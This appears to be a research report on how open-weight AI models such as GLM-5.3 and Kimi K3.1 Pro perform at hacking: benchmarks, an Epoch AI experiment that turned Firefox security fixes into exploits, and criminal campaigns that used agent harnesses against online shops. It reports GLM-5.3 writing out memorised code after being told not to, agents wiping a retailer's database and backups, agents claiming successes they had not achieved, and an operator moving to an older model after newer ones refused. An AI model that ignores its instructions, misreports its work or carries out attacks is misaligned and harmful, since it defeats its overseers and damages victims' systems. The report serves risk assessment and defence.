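Outside testers found a similar improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute concluded in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also noted that in September CAISI had judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

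Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, which came out in April, to give defenders time to fix their software before attackers had an equally capable model. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so judging by this test, that head start lasted about four months, at least for exploit building.

Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known vulnerabilities. That was slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and also ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, so it was closer to the best closed models at finding flaws than at building exploits. Zhipu also said that work with Chinese universities and security companies had uncovered 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. This is more impressive than a test score because the flaws are in real software, but it doesn't show how much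 of the work the model did without its human partners.

### Irregular's scenarios and the memorised code

The security research company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 longer attacks based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover when something failed. It completed three of the 13 attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

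*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in those three, GLM-5.3 moved from one compromised application to internal services, coordinated work across several machines, and repaired its own scripts when they broke. Much of this is tedious work that used to require a team. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

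The cheating in Pogorelec's title happened in other tests, where Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and told GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had seen many such programs during training. Irregular reviewed successful runs and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of them. The code sometimes gave an early clue and sometimes only confirmed a flaw the model had already found. This did not break the rules, but Irregular then ran further tests in which it expressly prohibited the model from writing out remembered code. GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers.

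GLM-5.3's results on planted flaws are less convincing because it used memorised code. A model that has memorised the original program can detect what the testers changed. With a real vulnerability, the memorised version probably contains the same flaw, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal it. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so the problem may inflate all models' scores without making open models' lag look smaller. The problem also concerns finding flaws in known code, so it doesn't explain the three completed attacks.

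The broken instruction matters because an attacker who leaves many agents unattended needs them to stay on target and avoid mistakes that attract attention. An agent that ignores restrictions is harder to control, which may make it more dangerous to bystanders, as with Morris's worm.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro on networks with basic defences

The newest results concern Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new ranges. Unlike The Last Ones, these have some of the protection a competent company would install. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first range has antivirus software on every machine and has had weaker login methods removed.

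| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small company network | 3 of 10 attempts completed | 2 of 10 |
| A harder version of Doing Life | Completed once | Came close, did not complete |
| Zero Energy, the hardest range | Not completed | Not completed |

The table is based on Martin (2026), *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. The results support AISI's conclusion that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 perform comparably, but they don't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better. With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten is just as uncertain. The results also show that basic precautions, which would stop many amateur attackers, don't reliably stop either model.

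AISI put the cost of a successful attack at about $42. If failed attempts cost about the same, an attacker whose agent succeeded as often as Kimi K3.1 Pro did on Doing Life would spend about $140 per success. Both figures cover only computing, and both are far below the $10,000 that RAND allowed for a lone professional's operation.

Moonshot's removal of hacking data may have made Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable, but the model still did at least as well as the best closed models of June. The removal also didn't lead it to refuse any of AISI's tasks, and AISI didn't have to modify or jailbreak it.

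### Whether the lag is shrinking

| Measured by | Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | Several hacking tests combined | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
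| AISI | New ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights |

The longest estimate of how far GLM-5.3 lags behind closed models comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that it scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Barry used an Epoch AI index that combines about fifteen tests, most of them about constructing exploits. A model that does unusually well on ExploitBench can be further behind when other tests are counted too.

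CAISI also combines test results using item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400), so a 400-point lead multiplies them by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about 91% of the time. This method lets CAISI compare models it has run on different tests, but the result is uncertain for a model run on only a few. CAISI based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone.

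Combined scores conflict on whether open-weight models lag more in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Epoch AI found the reverse, though for different models and dates. It put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking, while its *Open-weight models* gives an average general lag of four months since January 2026. The lag also depends on what developers train for. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 specifically for hacking, and the model beat Kimi K3's ExploitBench score by 22 points within about a month, so a single release can change the lag more than a year's trend does.

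A test's age also affects how far open-weight models appear to trail closed ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against measuring every generation of models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made. If closed models have already solved nearly all of an old test, an open-weight model can appear to catch up because closed models have little room left to improve their scores. A new test built to be hard for the latest closed models leaves more room for scores to differ, so it may show a large gap.

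Measuring by task length gives a similar lag for the start of 2026. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to estimate the length of job a model can handle, measured in human working time. That length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trailed closed ones by 5.7 months, so an open model could handle jobs about half as long as the best closed model could. Raising the token limit made a bigger difference than this lag. GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1-hour jobs to 10.5-hour jobs when the researchers raised its limit from two million tokens to ten million.

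Open-weight models' lag behind closed models probably shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. AISI's figures fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, and it noted that the newer result came despite fast progress in closed models. There is little sign that the lag has shrunk further since. AISI said in December that the gap had broadly held, and Epoch AI's general measure rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

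A steady lag is not very reassuring, because open-weight models still improve as fast as the closed models they follow. The date when a dangerous ability becomes public matters more to defenders than the length of the lag. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking ability, so on that trend closed models would have reached its level only around November 2026. If GLM-5.3 really equals Mythos Preview at building exploits, anyone could download that ability by August, three months before any closed model would have had it on the earlier trend.

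Martin reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. Those closed models include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have both completed Zero Energy, the range that Kimi K3.1 Pro failed to complete.

### What the tests leave out

The Last Ones was an easy target in several ways. It had no defenders or security software, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. Its builders also created a route from the first machine to the last. A real network may have no such route, or only one that nobody finds. In a real company, a model that tried hundreds of passwords might trigger an alert within minutes, and an administrator could disconnect the machine it was using.

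AISI's newer ranges have basic protection but still no human defenders. Martin quotes AISI as cautioning that its results don't necessarily show a model "could compromise a well-defended network". A defender who suspects an intrusion can change passwords, take systems offline and search for other affected machines, so the attacker's knowledge of the network soon goes out of date. The tests don't measure how well GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro would perform against such a defender.

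The tests also start partway through an attack. AISI's runs on The Last Ones began with the attacker already inside the network. An outsider would first have to get in by deceiving an employee, buying access or finding an exposed system, which may be fairly easy or very hard depending on how careful the target is.

The tests may also understate what a determined attacker could do with the same weights. AISI said its July setup probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because AISI did not try every adjustment that might have improved their performance. An attacker could write a better harness, train the model further, give it a larger token budget or step in when it gets stuck. Attackers can choose their targets, and a low success rate matters less to someone who can try many. Epoch AI has also tested GLM-5.3 on real software, using fixes for the Firefox browser.

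The lag may also overstate the advantage of closed models for some attackers. The institutes tested the American models with the filters off, but ordinary customers get them with the filters on. A criminal who cannot get past the filters may therefore find GLM-5.3 more useful than a closed model that scores twice as high with its filters off.

All these tests measure models working alone. Low-resource actors also include people with little training, who might use a model as an adviser or supervise it as it works. To measure how much a model helps them, researchers could give one group of novices a model and another group only internet search, then compare what each could do. Meta ran a simpler experiment in 2024 with its open-weight Llama 3.1. In a set of tests called CyberSecEval 3, 62 employees, about half of them novices, tried hacking exercises without the model and then with it. Meta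 found no statistically significant improvement. Llama 3.1 is now very old, and participants used it as a chatbot, not as an agent that worked for hours by itself.

No comparable public experiment appears to exist for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. An agent that completes an attack on a network alone needs less skill from its user than Llama 3.1 did. But a novice still has to get the model running, obtain access to a target and notice when the agent is wrong. In the tests on simulated networks, professional researchers handle all of that.

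## How published security fixes become attacks

Software makers fix most of the serious flaws that people report to them, but no fix reaches every user at once. The patch gap is the time between when a security fix becomes publicly visible and when it reaches users. During that time an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong, then attack people who don't have it yet. This used to take an expert days or weeks. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done it for six Firefox releases in a row, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

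### From discovery to installation

Someone finds a flaw and tells the software's maker privately, and a developer writes a fix. If the software is open source, as Firefox is, the fix goes into a public repository where anyone can read it. Some time later the maker ships an update with the fix. Users then install the update, which for a browser usually means restarting it.

The wait between the public fix and the update can be long. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found a median wait of 19 days for 18 Firefox fixes from early 2026. That is fast for the industry, where companies often take weeks or months to repair flaws in the software they run.

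Windows works differently because Microsoft keeps its source code private. Outsiders first see a fix when the update appears, normally on the second Tuesday of the month, so the patch gap is the time users take to install it. According to Xiao and colleagues, Windows Autopatch, which updates company computers automatically, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's devices. It forces a restart only on day 11.

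A security fix shows attackers where the old version was wrong. For example, the clinic website let any logged-in patient see other patients' records. The fix might be a single new line that checks whether a record belongs to the person asking for it. Anyone who reads that line learns that older copies lack the check. Mozilla tries to hide this information by describing security fixes as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), so an attacker has to pick them out from many harmless changes.

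Specialists call a publicly known flaw an N-day, as opposed to a zero-day. Attackers have long compared old and new versions of programs to find N-days, but few people could do it well. WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread around the world in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft released the fix for the flaw it exploited. In 2020 the security company Mandiant studied 25 N-days and found that attackers had needed a month or more to exploit 16 of them. An organisation that installed every update within a month would have been safe in those 16 cases, because people who could turn a published fix into an exploit were scarce.

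### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each Firefox release, GLM-5.3 received that version of the browser, some simple tools and the information public on the release date. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached ordinary users and gave it no further help, KIberblick reports. GLM-5.3 had to recognise which changes concerned security and decide which of them to use. It had up to 48 hours.

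The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded, without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker who did this to real users could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in, and then use some online services in their name. Firefox has about 200 million users.

GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six releases from between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest success took 12 hours, and the computing for a successful attack cost about $1,000 per release.

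Every attack on the most recent versions of Firefox relied on an unpublished flaw as well as the public fixes. GLM-5.3 found this flaw again in each attempt. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the repair to make further attacks of this kind harder, but it is not known whether GLM-5.3 could also defeat version 159.0.

Six successes out of six is less impressive than it sounds, because the releases were three main versions of Firefox and one small update to each, all from the same six weeks. They shared most of their code, and some shared the unpublished flaw. The experiment is strong evidence that GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox as it was that autumn, but weaker evidence of how often it would succeed against versions from other periods. The attacks also needed an unpublished flaw, which shows that GLM-5.3 can do more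 than read published fixes. Publishing fixes more slowly would not have hidden that flaw.

None of the companies that ran GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI stopped the work, and neither did Zhipu on its own service. The researchers presented the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would, so an attacker could probably do the same through a hosting company, without buying a server.

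### The failure against Chrome

Epoch AI also tried the approach on Google's Chrome and spent around $100,000 on computing without a comparable success. The same method and model, GLM-5.3, had defeated another browser for $1,000, so the failure matters for estimating what criminals can do with the model. Ament and colleagues don't regard the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable model might have succeeded. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate, and Moonshot published its weights within a week.

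Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. Antipov's *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия* (2026) also gives a price of about $20. These prices are compatible with Epoch AI's $100,000 figure because they are for one successful attack, while the $100,000 paid for a series of failed attempts.

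The tasks also differed. In ExploitBench, the model starts from a known flaw. Epoch AI didn't point the model to any flaw and asked for a complete attack on the browser people were using at the time. If Flash also started from a known flaw, someone else had already done much of its work.

Another of Anthropic's tests was closer to Epoch AI's. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that one of the company's researchers set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a local copy of "a popular browser". The model found several unknown flaws without relying on published fixes, and combined them into a web page that read a visitor's files. The researcher spent less than an hour supervising it. But that researcher's job is testing what models can attack, and an hour of such a person's advice may help a stuck model a great deal.

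### Anthropic's study of closed models

Four months before Epoch AI's experiment, Xiao and colleagues measured how well Anthropic's models, with their safeguards switched off, could turn security fixes into exploits. Mythos Preview performed best.

| | Epoch AI, Firefox | Anthropic, Firefox | Anthropic, Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview |
| What the model received | Public information, in which it had to find the fixes | The fix for each flaw | The program before and after the fix, a comparison of the two, and Microsoft's notice |
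| Target | The whole browser | The part that runs web programs, by itself | A running copy of Windows Server |
| Successes | 6 of 6 releases | 8 of 18 flaws | 8 of 21 flaws |
| Cost | About $1,000 per release | Not reported | About $2,000 per exploit |

On Firefox, Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. If an attacker had begun when Mozilla published the first of those fixes, the exploit would have been ready 18 days before the update. Claude Opus 4.8, which was publicly available at the time, built two exploits. It could crash the program using 11 of the 18 flaws, and Mythos Preview could using 14, so the two models differed much less in understanding a fix than in building an exploit from it.

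The Windows results are more surprising because Mythos Preview had no source code. It worked from the finished program files, which lack most of the names and structure that help a human reader. It still made Windows crash with 18 of the 21 flaws and built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker could use these exploits only if they could already run programs on the computer.

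Microsoft publishes a rating of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and many administrators use such ratings to decide which updates can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered crashes with 13 of those 14, and it gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Xiao and colleagues point out that the ratings assume human attackers.

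GLM-5.3's perfect record doesn't mean it is better at this work than Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.3 could choose which flaws to use and needed only one success per release, while Mythos Preview had to work on every flaw on the list. Their budgets also differed greatly. Anthropic allowed three million tokens for each Firefox attempt, while $1,000 would buy roughly two billion tokens for GLM-5.3 if it costs about as much to run as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's tests.

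GLM-5.3's task was also harder because it had to get past all of the browser's protections. In Anthropic's earlier work on Firefox, Claude's exploits worked only in a test environment from which researchers had removed some of those protections. Nobody has published a similar result for an open-weight model on closed software such as Windows. Ament and colleagues did not test closed software, but they expect the danger to grow as the models improve.

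### What a lone attacker would still need

A thousand dollars and two days fall within the lowest category on RAND's scale, an amateur working for a few days. But Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project. Six attacks at $1,000 each come to $6,000, which leaves at least $94,000 for preliminary tests and for building a realistic environment cut off from the internet. The total is more than ten times what RAND allowed for a lone professional's operation, and it covers only the running of models, not the researchers' time.

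An attacker could skip some of this work. Epoch AI had to make sure that the model saw nothing published after each release date, and it repeated the work for several versions. Someone attacking today's Firefox can use today's information. The rest of the money went toward gaining experience, including learning what to ask for and how to tell a real success from a false one, and toward finding out that Firefox could be exploited. An amateur with $1,000 could easily have chosen Chrome and ended up with nothing.

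Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator can now turn a month of fixes into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without specialised expertise. Their study supports the claim about money fairly well, although the eight Windows exploits together cost $15,700. Its support for the claim about expertise is weaker, because Anthropic's specialists prepared the comparisons of old and new files, set up a test machine on which any success would be obvious, and wrote programs to check the results.

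Still, only one person has to do that preparation well. As with Mirai, a novice could use a harness that somebody else had built and published without understanding it. The experiments so far show that a skilled individual with some money can do work that used to need a specialist team, but not that a beginner can do it unaided.

An exploit is also only part of an attack. An attacker who builds a malicious web page must still get people to visit it, collect the stolen files, and use any passwords before their owners change them. Epoch AI did none of this, but *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article for the investment firm a16z, describes a case outside the laboratory, in which an operator ran agents on a cheap open-weight model. In August, the agents wrote exploits for two flaws in print-management software that had become public four days earlier, and then broke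 into real organisations.

### Closing the gap faster

Ament and colleagues want developers to keep security fixes private until the update is ready, and to move fixes more quickly from test versions to the version most people use. They also advise against publishing several fixes at once when an attacker could combine the flaws. More generally, they say developers should assume that somebody will use any published fix to attack the current release.

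Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates, which helps, but perhaps not enough. If developers publish fixes evenly through the week and each one goes out with the next update, the average wait is three and a half days. GLM-5.3 needed between 12 and 48 hours, so an attacker would often have a day or more before the update shipped, and longer against people who put off restarting their browser. A company that installs updates promptly can still be exposed until the update ships, and only the software's maker can shorten that wait.

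Open-source projects depend on volunteers to read and test each other's changes, and fewer of them can check a fix that is kept private. Secrets also leak. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before any public fix existed. In October, during the surge in disclosures that Lambert (2026) discusses in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, word got out about two critical flaws in PHP, a language that most websites use. According to Ezra and Zhang, attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix was available, so installing updates promptly would not have protected anyone from them.

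Releasing fixes quickly also carries risk. Makers usually send an update to a small share of users first, so that a mistake breaks few machines. In July 2024, a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released without this step crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a single day. Xiao and colleagues see having fewer flaws to fix as a more lasting remedy, for example by rewriting critical parts of programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. That would take years for software as large as a browser.

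Browsers are close to the best case because they update themselves and their makers can ship a new version within days. KIberblick reports that Epoch AI's researchers are especially worried about router firmware and phone operating systems, which often take weeks or months to receive a fix. Hospitals and factories may also have to wait, either because a medical device or industrial controller has to run without interruption until planned maintenance or because only the manufacturer can change its software. If the manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting the product, it never gets fixed.

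The same $1,000 would also buy an attacker far more attempts, against far more victims, if the target were a type of device that is slow to get updates. An exploit for Firefox may lose most of its value within a week or two, once users have updated. One for a router that nobody updates could work for years, and many routers can be reached directly from the internet, so the attacker does not have to wait for a victim to open a web page. Neither experiment included such devices, however, and some may be harder to attack than a browser for reasons unrelated to updates.

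## How one operator runs many intrusions at once

In the autumn of 2026, a Chinese-speaking operator used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops. Within about three weeks, the agents had broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, at a cost of roughly $5,000 in model use. A skilled hacker could probably have managed any one of those break-ins, but nobody working alone could have made 1,200 attempts in that time. The operator used a harness and gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters.

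### What a harness adds to a model

A harness can split a big job among several copies of a model, pass notes between them, retry after a failure and run many jobs at once. Software companies use the same arrangement to write and test code.

Cairn, the free harness that ran the 1,200-site campaign, was built for more than hacking. Snorre Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026), a report for the security company NorForge, describes it as a general problem solver. Each job has a starting point and a goal. Agents post what they find on a board that every agent on the job can read, and a person can add hints there. If one agent learns that a company runs a second website, another can start on that site without repeating the search. Because the findings stay on the board, a job can continue after one copy of the model runs out of working memory.

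Retries matter because most attempts fail. The successful intrusions took just under 23 hours on average, and some jobs ran for more than five days, according to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний*. Few people would spend 23 hours on an ordinary shop's website. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, describes agents that found no weakness in a large company's main application. They moved on to another of its systems and, after hours of trial and error, reported breaking in. This impressed Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades.

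The best figures on parallel work come from a different campaign, which the Israeli company Gambit Security uncovered in September. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, found that the operator had run a scanning tool called Strix 146 times between 23 and 31 August. The scans ran for a combined 633 hours within 195 hours of clock time, so on average more than three were running at once. One person working eight hours a day would need 79 days to work 633 hours.

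The 1,200-site campaign was larger. If its failed attempts also lasted 23 hours on average, the agents worked for about 27,600 hours, with about 55 jobs running at any moment. That is about 690 working weeks, four times the effort RAND's scale assigns to a ten-person criminal syndicate for one operation. But an agent probably gets less done in an hour than an experienced professional, and the agents' hours were spread over more than a thousand websites, many of them probably poorly protected, while a syndicate would spend its hours on one well-defended target.

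### What people still do

Someone still has to decide whom to attack. In the 1,200-site campaign, the operator chose a type of victim, online shops in four countries, and software seems to have supplied the individual targets. This works for a criminal who doesn't care which shop gets robbed, but an operator who wants to shut down a particular hospital or power company can't switch to an easier target.

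The operator Gambit studied was more closely involved. A harness called Hermes coordinated the work, and the operator typed 1,951 prompts into it over 260 sessions, which Sela says was only a few per target. Most prompts started an attack, gave the agent a general next step, or told it what to do once it was inside. The operator acted as a supervisor and sometimes asked the agent whether a finding was worth pursuing.

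Supervising agents well still takes knowledge. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, a study of how attackers use AI, found that sophistication varied widely with what the people involved already knew. In *The agentic shift*, Control Risks likewise expects a small group of skilled people to direct agents that do most of the work of an espionage campaign. As in the browser experiments, there is stronger evidence that agents increase how much a skilled person can do than that they replace the skill.

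Unattended agents can also do damage that their operator didn't intend. The agents in Gambit's case had routines for removing traces of their work, and at a bicycle retailer these routines destroyed 180 database tables, including backups, according to Antipov. A thief who wants to keep collecting card numbers from a shop has no obvious reason to wipe its database.

Finally, people have to pay for the models and turn access into money. A stolen card number is valuable only to someone who can use or sell it, and a buyer may cheat the seller or work for the police. Using agents to break into more shops doesn't bring a matching increase in trustworthy buyers.

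### Gambit's discovery

The campaign that Gambit uncovered began in July 2026. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) lists a major US airline and a Fortune 500 hospitality company among the victims. More than 600,000 stolen card records came from two of the companies. Gambit also found skimmers, programs that copy card details as customers type them in, on the sites of 19 named victims and on more than 100 other websites.

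Gambit could study the operation in detail because the operator left a server open to the internet. It contained logs, stolen data and the agents' reports of what they had done. Agents sometimes claim successes they haven't had, so Sela's team compared the reports with the stolen data and with skimmers on live websites. A substantial part of what the agents reported was accurate, so the team gave some credence to the claims it couldn't check.

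Gambit worked with the internet company Cloudflare and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation to take down the operator's servers. Cloudflare said the operator kept creating new ones, according to InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026).

### The Cairn campaign

Gambit's report prompted Fagerland to look for other careless operators. People control Cairn through a web page, or panel, and many had put theirs on the internet without a password. From about 2 October, Fagerland found more than 20 panels that probably belonged to criminals, and could read what their agents were doing. Some other open panels belonged to professionals doing authorised security tests, who were accidentally exposing their clients' weaknesses.

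Fagerland treats fourteen of the criminal panels as one cluster because of the evidence they have in common. Together they held more than 1,100 attack projects. This is the operation that began on 25 September, and by mid-October its agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The evidence could have come from one person or from a few people sharing the work. News reports describe "one hacker", while Fagerland also calls the cluster a group.

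Fagerland did not publish the victims' names. Reporters identified some of them by examining the Cairn activity, according to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026). The victims they identified included the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Deere said it had acted on the incident and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja said the hackers had entered a separate site that held only product support information. Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a website that an outside supplier ran for it. Two smaller businesses confirmed break-ins, and the other companies did not reply.

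The count of more than 100 companies is therefore an estimate based largely on what the agents recorded. NorForge confirmed part of it independently. For example, researchers found that the website of a large parts supplier had a working backdoor, which lets an intruder return later.

The cluster appeared to want lasting access to shops' payment systems so that it could profit later. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hackers took, if any, so many of the breaches may not have made any money yet. Fagerland saw no obvious state activity on any of the panels, but assumed that government hackers would know how to secure theirs. The panels show what careless criminals do, and more careful ones may also be more skilled.

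Antipov reports that the open panels displayed hundreds of passwords, access keys and other secrets, and that an automatic check found 11% of them were valid. This put the victims at further risk, because any other criminal who found a panel could have used these secrets. The panels also seemed to let outsiders interfere with the agents, though the researchers did not try it.

Other criminals used Cairn too. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three groups or individuals who used it to keep access to systems or to steal money. One took a large collection of card data, and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. On 30 November, SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) described an attacker's server running Cairn and Strix agents that had breached three payment processors and taken 737,793 cards and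 more than four million records. Because a payment processor handles cards for many shops, this operator collected more cards than Gambit's operator with far fewer break-ins.

One person may have run both of the campaigns that Gambit and NorForge described. In each, the operator wrote in Chinese, attacked online shops and apparently ran Cairn on the same DeepSeek model, and the larger campaign began three days after Gambit published its report. If one person did run both, the two cases are weaker evidence of a wide trend, although the other Cairn users show that the method has already spread beyond a single operator.

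### What $50 per breach means

Dividing $5,000 by 1,200 sites gives about $4 per target, and dividing it by 100 companies gives $50 per breach. The success rate is 100 out of 1,200, or about 8%. The three numbers are connected:

cost per breach = cost per target ÷ success rate

| | Cost per target | Success rate | Cost per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | $4.17 | 8.3% | $50 |
| Success rate halves | $4.17 | 4.2% | $100 |
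| Model use becomes ten times cheaper | $0.42 | 8.3% | $5 |
| Both | $0.42 | 4.2% | $10 |

If shops improved their security enough to halve the success rate of attacks, any given set of targets would include half as many victims. But if the price of models also fell tenfold, an operator could attack ten times as many shops on the same budget, and each successful attack would still cost less than before.

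These figures are rough. Fagerland estimated the cost of model use without bills. If a quarter of the agents' reported successes were false, the cost per real breach would be $67. But some of the 1,200 attempts may still have been under way in mid-October, and any that succeeded later would lower the cost per breach.

The $50 also covers only model use. If the operator spent another $2,000 on servers and put in 100 hours of work worth $30 an hour, the total would be $10,000, or $100 per breach. If model prices then fell tenfold, the cost per breach would fall only to $55, because the other costs would stay the same. As models get cheaper, human work and infrastructure make up a larger share of the total cost.

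At a success rate of 8.3%, 35 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one breach, for about $146. The attacker can't choose which shop is breached. Sending the same agents against one well-run company 35 times would probably achieve much less.

The $25 in Gambit's title is the average cost of a completed scan, based on 101 scans, whether or not the operator then got into the company. Sela estimated that the whole campaign cost $12,000 to $18,000. That is about $440 to $670 for each of the 27 companies known from September, although the true figure must be lower because there were other victims from July onwards. It is also two or three cents for each of the 600,000 stolen cards. Nearly all of the known haul came from two companies, so the average haul per breach is a poor guide to what an attacker can expect to earn.

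### Whether open weights made the difference

Forlini (2026) says in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the Cairn operator used a combination of DeepSeek and "Claude Code models". But Claude Code is Anthropic's programming harness, and it can also run other companies' models. Antipov reports that researchers inferred from worker process names that the operator had used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Claude Code. A Claude model may have done part of the work, or Claude Code may have been running only DeepSeek, in which case the campaign used no closed model.

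It is also unclear where DeepSeek ran. The operator could have run it on rented or owned computers, used DeepSeek's own service or paid another hosting company. An estimated bill for tokens does not prove that the operator used a paid service, because a researcher can put a price on tokens wherever a model processes them.

In Gambit's case, the operator reached every model through OpenRouter, a paid service that gives customers access to models from many companies. Cairn ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and Strix ran on GLM-5.2 and later DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hermes ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model. The operator had spent $7,005.71 in four weeks through an account that OpenRouter could have closed. Open weights gave this operator no more secrecy than a closed model would have, because the operator never ran the models privately.

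Low price is a more convincing explanation. In AISI's tests, a long run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a seventieth as much as one with Claude Opus. If the same ratio applied to the Cairn campaign, doing all the work with Opus would have cost about $350,000, or $3,500 per breach. A lone professional on RAND's scale could not have paid that, so the cheap model would have made a campaign of this size affordable. The estimate assumes both models would need the same number of tokens, but a stronger model might need fewer.

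But DeepSeek could be just as cheap without publishing its weights, because it also sells access to its models. Publishing them matters more when someone tries to stop the operator, because the operator can then move to another host. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Forlini that open models can be harder to set up but cost attackers less than similarly capable closed ones.

Refusals may also have mattered. According to Sela, Gambit's operator settled on Opus 4.6 after newer models refused the requests. Anthropic could still withdraw Opus 4.6, but nobody can withdraw GLM-5.2 or the DeepSeek models. So the benefit of open weights to this operator was probably a cheap supply that was hard to cut off. There is little sign that either operator needed secrecy from a model provider, since both had left much more revealing evidence on their own servers.

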